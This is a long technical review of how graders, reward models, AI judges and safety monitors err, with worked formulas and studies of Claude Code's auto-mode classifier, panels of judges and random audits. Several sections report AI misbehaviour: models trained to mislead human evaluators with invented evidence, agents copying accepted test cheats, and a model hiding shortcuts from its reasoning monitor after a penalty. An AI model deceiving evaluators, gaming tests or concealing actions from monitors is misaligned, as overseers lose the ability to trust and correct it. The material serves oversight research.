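Which way a grader leans depends partly on the verdict it gives when it finds nothing. A reviewer who finds no flaw passes the work, but an answer checker that finds no match with the key fails it. Xu, He and colleagues train on rejected answers and treat accepted ones as unlabelled, because a failed test reveals a specific bug while a pass means only that the available checks found no violation.

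Suppose that a piece of work contains k flaws and that a reviewer notices each with probability d, independently of the others. The reviewer passes the work with probability

f = (1 − d)ᵏ.

With d = 0.3, the reviewer passes 17% of pieces with five flaws but 70% of pieces with one. Careful work with a single serious mistake is therefore much more likely to pass than careless work, even if the reviewer's attention never varies.

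This explanation does not fit rubric judges as well, because they are supposed to find evidence before they give credit. Their false passes come from reading too generously. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. In 36.0% of these cases, the response met only part of a criterion with several parts. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response never stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a loose match, such as a related concept or the right general topic. The weak and strong judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak judge made about seven times as many.

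Preference data can build generosity into a reward model. Developers usually train these models on pairs of responses, fitting scores so that the probability that raters prefer response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

If raters choose the more confident of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the reward model learns to add ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, for confidence. If they choose the better of two equally confident answers 55% of the time, it adds only about 0.20 for quality, so a confident but worse answer scores higher than a better one that sounds less confident. Length and agreement with the user can raise scores in the same way.

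*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. It lists verbosity, sycophancy and self-certification (credit for an answer's claims about itself) among the biases. A judge that overrates long answers may underrate short ones, so such biases do not always favour passing. They favour it overall when most answers have the feature the judge overrates, and training pushes a policy to add that feature.

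Reward models and judges may also have seen too few convincing wrong answers. If the wrong examples in their training data are mostly clumsy, they can learn to recognise clumsiness rather than error. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that fits this explanation, in which a judge's false-pass rate on content-free responses fell to 0.1% after researchers trained it on unfinished responses labelled as wrong. This training may not protect against other tricks. In another study, judges trained to reject known triggers still passed between 9% and 31% of responses containing newly discovered ones.

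The evidence that judges favour their own work is mixed. Zhang reports that Khullar and colleagues (2026) found AI monitors more lenient towards an action when the structure of the conversation implied it was their own, but not when they were simply told it was. A second study in Zhang's summary found no such preference when models judged revisions of their own drafts. Zhang also varied what judges were told about who had written a piece of code. The judges showed no sign of favouring code labelled as their own, and the one clear effect was that they were harsher on code they had actually written. Developers should therefore avoid presenting an action to a monitor as the monitor's own earlier turn, but general favouritism is unlikely to explain rates like those Jain and colleagues measured.

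### Human evaluators

People also become more lenient when a model learns what persuades them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on a reward meant to reflect human approval, then gave evaluators three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. The training made the models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. The evaluators' false-pass rate rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18 points on programming problems. The models had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tried.

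Training can raise the false-pass rate, f, by making more wrong answers persuasive, even if the evaluators do not change. Suppose they pass 30% of unpersuasive wrong answers and 80% of persuasive ones. If one wrong answer in ten is persuasive, f is 35%. If training raises that share to six in ten, f becomes 60%.

The study used small models of the time and hurried evaluators, so its exact figures are weak evidence about expert review of current systems. Experts can be harsh too. In a later METR study, from 2026, maintainers were harsh towards human patches that their projects had already merged. That study did not measure how many bad patches they would have passed.

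### How the lean shifts as the policy improves

Zhou and colleagues measured how a judge's errors change with the model it grades. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once, so both models' wrong answers came from the same problems. Nearly all of the 15 judges showed the same trend, in knowledge and language reasoning as well as mathematics, and it appeared again in a further test with a 235-billion-parameter model.

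The cause seems to be the kind of mistake each model makes. Weak models contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while strong models more often made an early error, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. When Zhou and colleagues used another model to count surface errors in the solutions, they found fewer in those from stronger models. In the reviewer formula above, that corresponds to fewer flaws and a lower chance of noticing each one.

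A judge whose catch rate falls can end up contributing almost nothing. Suppose a weak model is right half the time, and the judge fails 10% of its right answers and passes 32% of its wrong ones. The share of wrong answers falls from 50% before judging to 26% among those that pass. Now suppose a strong model is right 80% of the time, and the judge fails 3% of its right answers and passes 83% of its wrong ones. The share of wrong answers falls only from 20% to 18%. The passing work is better than the weak model's, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the stronger model.

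Gupta and Joshi report from the same study that judges failed more correct answers as problems became harder, from 0.6% in the easiest quarter of problems to 49.0% in the hardest. Their ability to catch wrong answers showed no consistent trend. The judges tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a mistake in their own solution could make them reject a correct answer. Such mistakes appeared in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. On hard language-reasoning problems, the judges did worse than chance, so J was below zero.

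The fourth premise therefore needs to change. Difficulty alone made these judges harsher towards correct work but did not make them lenient. They became lenient when the wrong answers looked competent. A policy that becomes more capable than its judge can therefore have more of its best answers rejected and more of its mistakes accepted.

More skilled judges helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers) levelled off at about 65%, or a J of 0.3. These models are now old, but newer judges must also grade newer policies. In an exploratory test by Zhang (2026), two frontier models judged wrong programs that had passed a benchmark's tests. They were weak at recognising their own errors, and even the best result on those was far below the same judge's score on a weaker model's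 errors.

Huang and colleagues found that rule-based answer checkers reject a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve more complex questions whose answers the rules handle badly. As policies get stronger, answer checkers therefore tend to become stricter and AI judges more lenient, which increases the bias each already has.

Training against a judge adds another source of drift, because the policy learns from the judge's verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the criteria for which a policy had newly earned credit. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the share of this new credit that the whole reference panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in medicine as the main 7-billion-parameter policy.

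Those shares could rise even at a constant f, since a policy that already meets the easier criteria has fewer real improvements left to make. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because policies trained with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B were graded on the same criteria, and their share of rejected credits stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The kinds of mistake also stayed the same throughout training, so the policies seem to have produced more of what the weak judge already misread rather than finding new weaknesses.

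*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar change with criteria written by physicians. A judge from the same family as the training reward passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected on about a quarter of the criteria before training and on nearly half afterward. Training also appeared less damaging when measured by the related judge than by the unrelated one, so a developer who checks a policy with a judge closely related to the one used in training will tend to underestimate the damage.

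## Missed violations in systems already in use

A coding agent often needs approval from its user or an automatic monitor before it deletes files or sends data to another server. The verdict takes effect at once, so if this overseer misses a violation, the harmful action goes ahead. According to the fifth premise, people investigate and correct false alarms while misses stay hidden, so the record of an overseer's errors understates its misses.

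### What the record leaves out

Statisticians call this problem verification bias. It arises when people check one kind of verdict against the truth more often than the other. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are violations. Its monitor stops 70 of the violations and 99 harmless actions. People investigate every alarm but discover only one in ten of the missed violations.

| | In reality | On record |
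|---|---|---|
| Violations stopped | 70 | 70 |
| Violations missed | 30 | 3 |
| Miss rate | 30% | 4% |
| False alarms | 99 | 99 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1% |

If the monitor misses a share f of violations and a share v of those misses comes to light, the recorded miss rate is

vf / (1 − f + vf).

When v is zero, the recorded miss rate is zero however bad the monitor is. The record also distorts decisions about the monitor. A looser setting might stop only 50 violations but cut false alarms to 30. The record would then show 69 fewer false alarms and only two more misses, even though 20 more violations got through.

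Published error rates can carry the same bias. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample excludes violations that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to overlook the same violations that people do, its true miss rate is above 17%. Even without this bias, a sample of 52 leaves a range of about 9% to 30% for the miss rate.

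The choice of test cases can matter even more. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent test of auto mode on 253 actions. The testers varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. The system missed 81% of the violations and raised false alarms on 19.8% of the harmless actions. Some actions, such as edits inside the project folder, never reach the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the violations that reached it. More than half of the actions were violations, so this test does not represent ordinary use either.

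Comparisons between overseers have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. The analysis covered only sessions that the company's safety pipeline had flagged. If the pipeline detects harm more reliably in one mode than in the other, that could create or hide a gap of this size.

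Missed violations often leave evidence, but nothing prompts anyone to look at it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model examine the full logs of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. Because every run was a known failure, the study could not measure how often such evidence exists when nobody notices a failure.

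False alarms can also go unnoticed if they don't interrupt anyone. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way to proceed, and the user takes over only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If false alarms block 0.4% of actions at random, the chance that any given three actions in a row are all blocked is about 1 in 16 million. A persistent false alarm, which blocks every version of a harmless action, reaches the user quickly. The fifth premise therefore fits better for persistent false alarms that interrupt people than for random ones that an agent can work around.

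### Repeated review

An obvious response to misses is to have several reviewers check each action. Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of violations and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless actions. The false alarms in the table are independent.

| Arrangement | Misses if independent | Misses if all share one blind spot | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| Five reviews, any one can block | 0.24% | 30% | 23% |
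| Five reviews, a majority must block | 16% | 30% | 0.1% |

If five reviewers each independently miss 30% of violations, the probability that all five miss a given violation is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. As with grading the same answer twice, adding reviewers reduces random misses but not systematic ones, and it adds false alarms if any single reviewer can block.

Real reviewers fall between these extremes. If a share s of violations lies in a common blind spot and each reviewer independently misses a share r of the rest, then k reviews let through

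s + (1 − s)rᵏ.

With s at 10% and r at 22%, each reviewer misses about 30% of violations. Five reviews let through 10%, about 40 times as many as if their errors were fully independent, and adding more reviews can't lower the rate below 10%.

A second reviewer can add little to the first, as a test by Anthropic shows. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a practice environment and, once per session, replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier used in auto mode blocked 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with about 16 expected if their errors had been independent. Adding the testers' review to the classifier's would therefore have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Perhaps some commands were harder to recognise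 as dangerous, which would make both reviewers more likely to miss them.

### Looking for something rare

Human reviewers also miss more violations when violations are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching for a target missed it 7% of the time when it was present in half of the trials and 30% when it was present in 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later studies that found the effect in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers.

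*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change consistently. The increase in required evidence was large, although smaller studies tended to report larger increases, which suggests the published average may be too high.

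A change of threshold alone can produce Wolfe's figures. Suppose the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve for images with a target and another for images without, with their centres three standard deviations apart. A threshold that misses 7% of targets raises false alarms on about 6% of the other images. Raising the threshold by roughly one standard deviation increases misses to 30% and cuts false alarms to 0.7%. In 1,000 images with ten targets, this adds about two misses and removes 57 false alarms, so the searcher would appear to have improved greatly if judged by total errors.

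Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, based on an experiment with 60 people. If mind wandering is the main cause, asking reviewers to lower their threshold for flagging violations would help less, because a reviewer whose attention has drifted may not take in the evidence.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several laboratory attempts to reduce missed rare targets. Forcing slower responses did not help. Neither did having two people search together; two people who both expect to find nothing are not independent reviewers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms.

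Feedback affects the threshold too. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when searchers learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. They also describe experiments in which people reported more targets after false feedback exaggerated the number of misses. Overseers of AI systems mostly hear about their false alarms, which would presumably lead them to report fewer violations, but the meta-analysis did not compare that kind of feedback.

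Automated auditors can develop a similar tendency if their rewards depend on what they find. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) model an auditor that earns a reward b for catching a violation, pays c for each inspection and pays a further a when the inspected work turns out to be good. Inspection is worthwhile only if the share of violations exceeds

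(a + c) / (a + b).

With b = 1, a = 0.3 and c = 0.1, that share is 31%. If violations made up 1% of the work, the reward for catching one would have to be about 40 to justify inspecting. Training therefore teaches the auditor to inspect less as the system under review improves, unless the rewards change too.

People who approve an agent's actions do a repetitive task in which dangerous actions are rare. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. That could explain why they refused so few commands overall, but the decline within a session is harder to explain that way.

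### Confidence in work that looks finished

Reviewers can miss most defects even when defects are common. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the automatic checks in two. In the other two, it had a silent defect, passing the checks but breaking a less obvious requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

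Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the final program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was almost the same whether or not they had fixed the defect, so their ratings would not have identified the bad work.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often this extra work could not have exposed the defect. In 23 cases, they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One program, for instance, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's balance. It would pass any test without a refund, but a single test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error. In five other cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise what it meant.

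Learning about their misses seemed to help participants. After the first three tasks, they saw how their programs had performed, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may account for part of the gain. Alertness may also fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, and those 11 cases involved just six people. The planted defects varied greatly in difficulty, with 8% resolved on one task and 75% on another, so the overall miss rate is a poor guide to other kinds of work.

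### When false alarms lead to misses

A developer can reduce misses by flagging more actions, but people stop responding to a monitor that is nearly always wrong. Claude Code's manual permission prompts cover many routine actions, and users approve 97% of them. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do not approve everything they see. A quarter of interactive sessions now start with the permission checks switched off. Anthropic published these figures to promote a replacement for the prompts, but experienced users elsewhere express the same conflict. *Hedwig* (2026), a study of oversight for coding agents, surveyed 21 such users. Of these, 13 worried about subtle bugs passing review, yet 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones to constant interruption.

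Auto mode's design reflects this problem. A fast filter checks each action, and a slower stage rechecks the actions the filter flags. The last two columns below show what would happen if 20 of 10,000 actions were violations.

| Classifier | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms | Violations caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 848 | 19 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 40 | 17 |

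The slower stage more than doubles the miss rate, but it reduces the number of false alarms for each violation caught from about 45 to between two and three. If a share u of users switches a monitor off, the overall miss rate becomes

u + (1 − u)f.

For the fast filter, this reaches 17% when u is 11%. If false alarms led more than about one in nine users to stop using the fast filter, while everyone kept the two-stage version, the two-stage version would stop more violations despite its higher f, so comparing f alone would favour the wrong monitor.

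This trade-off does not justify every miss. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" proposed code changes does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. This error is systematic, so running the same classifier again is unlikely to correct it.

### How misses multiply

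A missed violation can also encourage further violations. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test. Agents in a team could read a record of earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. When an agent saw a teammate's accepted cheat, it cheated 94% of the time, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. If all 15 teammates of one cheater read the record, that difference amounts to 13 or 14 further violations. The models' weights never changed, so this spread does not depend on training.

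Agents were more likely to copy a cheat if the record called it accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Acceptance also made warnings from honest teammates much less effective. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was labeled accepted.

In one experiment, rejecting cheats gave much less protection against further cheating than the AI reviewer's error rate would imply. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat, nearly always one labelled as rejected. The rejected code showed them how to pass the faulty test. If other agents can read what a grader rejects, strict grading can keep a violation out of the finished product without stopping its spread.

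The experiments do not isolate false passes as the cause, because the faulty test also failed every honest solution. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%. When the test was identified as faulty in the record, copying by one model fell from 86% to 44%. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents without acceptance labels, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but every agent followed the rule on the next problem.

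Penalizing the violations an overseer can see may increase the number it misses. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while features of solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

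If those features fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start (89 mentioned, 11 unmentioned), there were 126 at the end (80 mentioned, 46 unmentioned). An overseer who counted only the mentioned ones would have recorded a 10% drop in shortcuts, while the total rose by about a quarter and the unmentioned ones about quadrupled.

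## Choosing and correcting an overseer

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 1,000 are violations, and either of two monitors could check them. The first monitor misses 5% of violations and raises false alarms on 5% of harmless actions. The second misses 20% and raises false alarms on 0.5%.

| | First monitor | Second monitor | No monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
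| False alarms | 4,950 | 495 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 99.3% | 99.0% |
| J | 0.90 | 0.795 | 0 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 16% | 62% | – |

The first monitor misses 150 fewer violations but raises 4,455 more false alarms. It is therefore the better choice only if a miss is more than about 30 times as harmful as a false alarm.

### Criteria for comparing graders

That comparison uses cost-weighted error, which multiplies each kind of error by its cost and adds the results. It suits any overseer whose verdicts take effect directly. Rough costs are enough, because the company only needs to know whether a miss is worse than 30 false alarms. Missing the deletion of a backed-up file is probably less bad than that, but missing the release of customer data to a stranger is worse. The company might sensibly use the second monitor for file edits and the first for network access.

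The break-even point depends on how common violations are. With 100 violations in 100,000 actions, the first monitor would be better only if a miss were worse than 300 false alarms. With 10,000 violations, the figure would be 2.7. Alarm fatigue also counts against the first monitor. If 16% of users switched it off, it would miss as many violations as the second.

Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally costly. That is seldom true of violations, and here it ranks the first monitor below having no monitor at all. J is also a cost-weighted error in disguise. With these numbers,

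J = 1 − misses/1,000 − false alarms/99,000,

so one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms. Choosing by J is right if that happens to be the real ratio of costs. But the ratio comes entirely from the base rate, and if violations were ten times rarer, J would treat a miss as equal to 999 false alarms.

When people have to investigate each alarm and have limited time, it matters what share of the alarms are real. Reviewers who can handle 1,295 alarms could check all of the second monitor's alarms and would find 800 violations. If they checked 1,295 of the first monitor's 5,900 alarms at random, they would find about 209.

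### J or precision in training

In training, an error matters through its effect on the policy. Researchers disagree about which errors to reduce, and Gupta and Joshi list this disagreement as unresolved. Some researchers advise developers to put precision (the share of passing work that is good) first, while Rad and colleagues favour J.

A grader's precision depends on the policy it grades as well as on its own error rates. A grader with f = m = 0.1 has a precision of 69% when a fifth of the policy's answers are right and 97% when four fifths are. Plesner and colleagues raise this problem with their own two AI judges. They measured each judge on answers from the policy it had trained, so a difference in precision could come from the policies as well as the judges.

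Most of the disagreement goes away once it is clear what happens to the work that passes. When 20% of answers are right, a strict grader (f = 0.02, m = 0.6) has a J of 0.38 and a precision of 83%, while a lenient one (f = 0.2, m = 0.05) has a J of 0.75 and a precision of 54%.

The strict grader is better for a developer who publishes every answer that passes, because precision is then the share of published answers that are correct. It is also better for resampling until an answer passes, where the maximum accuracy depends on (1 − m)/f. Dorner and colleagues find that, for a fixed amount of computing, this kind of resampling is more accurate than picking the highest-scored of N samples.

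GRPO learns from rejected answers too, so precision is the wrong measure for it. With random errors and very large groups, the right measure is J/s, where s is the standard deviation of the rewards. At 20% accuracy, J/s is 1.6 with the lenient grader and 1.3 with the strict one. At 1% accuracy, it is 1.8 with the lenient grader and 2.5 with the strict one, and the two are equal at about 9%. J alone is therefore a good guide only to whether a policy will improve, and J/s is a better guide to how fast. Neither is a useful guide if the policy can learn to trigger the false passes.

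How a developer uses a verdict can matter more than the verdict's quality. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained without an answer key, learning from their own most common answer to each question. The researchers added a verifier whose passes were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Using its verdicts to give some answers more weight in the vote improved training on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them to discard answers made the results worse.

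### Requiring graders to agree

A developer who can't find a better grader can combine several. Suppose two graders each have f = 0.2 and m = 0.1.

| Rule | f | m | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader alone | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Both must pass the work, independent errors | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Both must pass the work, same false passes, independent false fails | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Either can pass the work, independent errors | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.63 |

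If two independent graders have the same error rates, requiring both to pass the work multiplies J by 1 + f − m, while letting either one pass it multiplies J by 1 + m − f. So requiring agreement raises J when the graders are lenient, as most AI judges are, and lowers it when they are strict. For strict answer checkers, it makes more sense to let a second grader pass work that the first rejected, as TinyV does.

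*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* applies the agreement rule to mathematical proofs, which have no answer key. Its method rejects a proof as soon as any verifier finds a convincing mistake. A more efficient version breaks long proofs into smaller parts.

If the two graders pass the same bad work but fail different good work, as in the third row of the table, adding the second grader only causes more good work to be rejected. Real graders share some of their false passes. If their false fails are independent, requiring agreement stops helping once the correlation between their false passes reaches 0.44.

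### Nine judges with two effective votes

Gupta and Joshi cite the claim that nine AI judges are worth about two independent votes. It comes from an experiment in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), where the judges were correlated at about that level. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had already answered the same question, and their most common answer counted as correct.

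Kohli recorded where each judge was wrong and calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. The average was 0.391. For k judges with average correlation φ, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of effective votes as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which is 2.18 for the nine judges. Five judges already have about 1.96 effective votes, and however many similar judges a developer adds, the total can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

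The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently, apart from finding the same items hard, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other question sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A developer has to test the candidates on work with known answers to identify the best judge, but that test would also show whether a panel is worth its cost.

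Unanimous agreement among the nine judges was much weaker evidence than it seemed because their errors were correlated. They all agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Judges from different developers were only slightly less correlated than judges from the same one, with an average correlation of 0.39 compared with about 0.44. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates from their disagreements, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

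Some of the shared errors may not be errors, because the sentence pairs came from a dataset built to study human disagreement. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes. It had 2.0 when the task was to choose the better of two responses. The nine models are now old, and Kohli did not test judges on code or long answers, where errors may be less alike. Kohli roughly estimates that ten people had four to six effective votes.

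If both false passes and false fails correlate at 0.39, requiring the two graders in the table to agree raises J from 0.70 to 0.74, rather than to the 0.77 that independent errors would give. A second AI judge therefore still helps, but a third or fourth adds little. A different kind of grader, such as a test suite alongside a judge, is more likely to make different mistakes.

### Sending doubtful work to a better grader

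A developer can use a cheap grader for clear cases and an expensive one for the rest. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) shows that the best policy of this kind has two thresholds. Work scoring above the upper threshold passes, work scoring below the lower one fails, and anything in between goes to the expensive grader.

The thresholds follow from the losses. Suppose a false pass has a loss of 30, a false fail has a loss of 1 and a perfect check has a loss of 0.3. If the work has probability h of being good, passing it unchecked has an expected loss of 30(1 − h), which is below 0.3 when h is above 0.99. Failing it unchecked has an expected loss of h, which is below 0.3 when h is below 0.3. Work with h between 0.3 and 0.99 should be checked. Because a false pass is much worse than a false fail, the cheap grader can reject work on moderate evidence but should pass it only when nearly certain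 that it is good.

The value of this arrangement depends on whether the cheap grader's scores are calibrated probabilities. The paper also gives an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds during use and keeps both error rates within chosen limits, whatever questions arrive. A version with fixed thresholds has a gap, because an answer that uses a trick to get a very high score from the cheap grader never reaches the expensive one.

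Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the strictness of a whole group of weak overseers. Each possible action has a score for its usefulness to the agent. From this they subtract λ times a penalty, which adds up how differently each overseer rates the action and a safe default, such as doing nothing. The agent takes the action with the highest remaining score, so a larger λ makes it more cautious. After each action, λ changes by

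η × (loss − α),

where η is a step size, α is the acceptable violation rate, and the loss is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise. With α = 1%, one violation raises λ by as much as 99 safe actions lower it. The average violation rate therefore settles at or below the target, even if the agent is trying to cause harm, provided that the default action is safe. In tests on software tasks and text-based games, the actual rates came close to the targets. In the software tests, the overseers were weaker than the hostile agent they constrained.

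The guarantee covers only violations that somebody observes. If only one in ten is observed, a system with a 1% target could settle at a true violation rate of 10%. Any method that adjusts an overseer from experience has this problem unless someone looks for missed violations.

### Reviewing unflagged work at random

Agarwal and colleagues propose a way to look for them, though they did not test it. An auditor flags answers that seem wrong, and every flagged answer goes to a more reliable judge, which could be a person. Each unflagged answer also goes to the judge with a small probability ρ. The random draw happens after the answer and the auditor's decision are final, so neither model can tell which unflagged answers the judge will review.

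Reviewing a random sample of unflagged actions gives an estimate of how many violations the overseer misses. In the opening example, the second monitor leaves 98,705 actions unflagged, including 200 violations. Reviewing a random 2% of them, about 1,974 actions, should turn up about four violations. Each reviewed action represents 50 unflagged actions, so four violations in the sample give an estimate of 200 in total.

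The estimate is rough, because finding four misses is consistent with a true total anywhere from about 55 to 510. Reviewing 10% would take 9,870 reviews and narrow the range to about 120 to 310. A company can get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by reviewing suspicious unflagged actions more often than others, as long as every action has some known chance of review. Each discovered miss then counts as one divided by its chance of review. The estimate counts misses according to the judge, so it excludes violations that the judge would also overlook.

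Agarwal and colleagues add that developers should not label an unreviewed answer as correct in the training data, because it has no verdict. A developer who did so would train the next grader to miss the same errors the current auditor misses.

Random review also changes what an auditor learns in training. If the auditor earns rewards only from its own flags, it is not penalized for staying silent. Agarwal and colleagues saw this when they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model, one as the solver and one as the auditor. Under one fixed set of rewards, the auditor was silent about 99.7% of the time by the middle of the run, although about 60% of the solver's answers to held-out problems were still wrong at the end.

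A penalty d for each exposed miss gives silence a cost. The share of violations above which inspection pays, given earlier as (a + c) / (a + b), becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + ρd),

where b is the reward for a catch, c the cost of inspecting and a the extra cost of a false alarm. In the earlier example, a 10% review rate and a penalty of 20 lower this threshold from 31% to 12%. If violations are rare, the review rate or the penalty has to be large before a trained auditor will look for them.

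The solver's incentives depend on the quality of the judge. If review is equally likely for good and bad work, the extra penalty that the solver can expect for misbehaving is proportional to

review rate × J × size of the penalty,

where J describes the judge. A judge with J = 0.7 therefore needs 43% more reviews than a perfect one to deter as much misbehaviour. False fails weaken deterrence as much as false passes do, because a solver that faces punishment for good work gains less by doing it.

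Agarwal and colleagues kept the auditor active in another way, by repeatedly switching between eight sets of rewards according to how well each had worked. The share of wrong answers fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed near 60% with fixed rewards. Much of the reduction came from the solver declining to answer, mostly on problems it would have got wrong. The researchers ran each method only once. On a separate benchmark, the solver again gave fewer wrong answers but also solved fewer problems than one trained with a simple fixed reward.

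### Training only on rejections

When a grader's rejections are reliable but its passes are not, a developer can train on the rejections alone. Xu, He and colleagues call this situation one-sided verifiability. Their method doesn't need estimates of f and m, unlike the reward corrections described earlier.

They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with three kinds of partial grader. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B. The last two columns show the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts, as judged by complete graders not used in training.

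| Problems | Grader in training | Passing answers that were wrong | Wrong answers rejected | GRPO | Rejections only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 64.5% | 87.9% | 15.9% | 19.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Public tests | 24.0% | 89.2% | 36.2% | 39.6% |
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 20.7% | 91.3% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and basic constraints | 73.0% | 34.8% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
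| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model itself | 46.3% | 12.5% | 74.4% | 75.3% |

The two error columns describe the model before training. The tests and constraint checks produced no false fails. When the model graded its own mathematics, 95.8% of the answers it rejected were wrong. It rejected few answers because its instructions told it to fail an answer only for a specific error that changed the result, and to pass it when in doubt.

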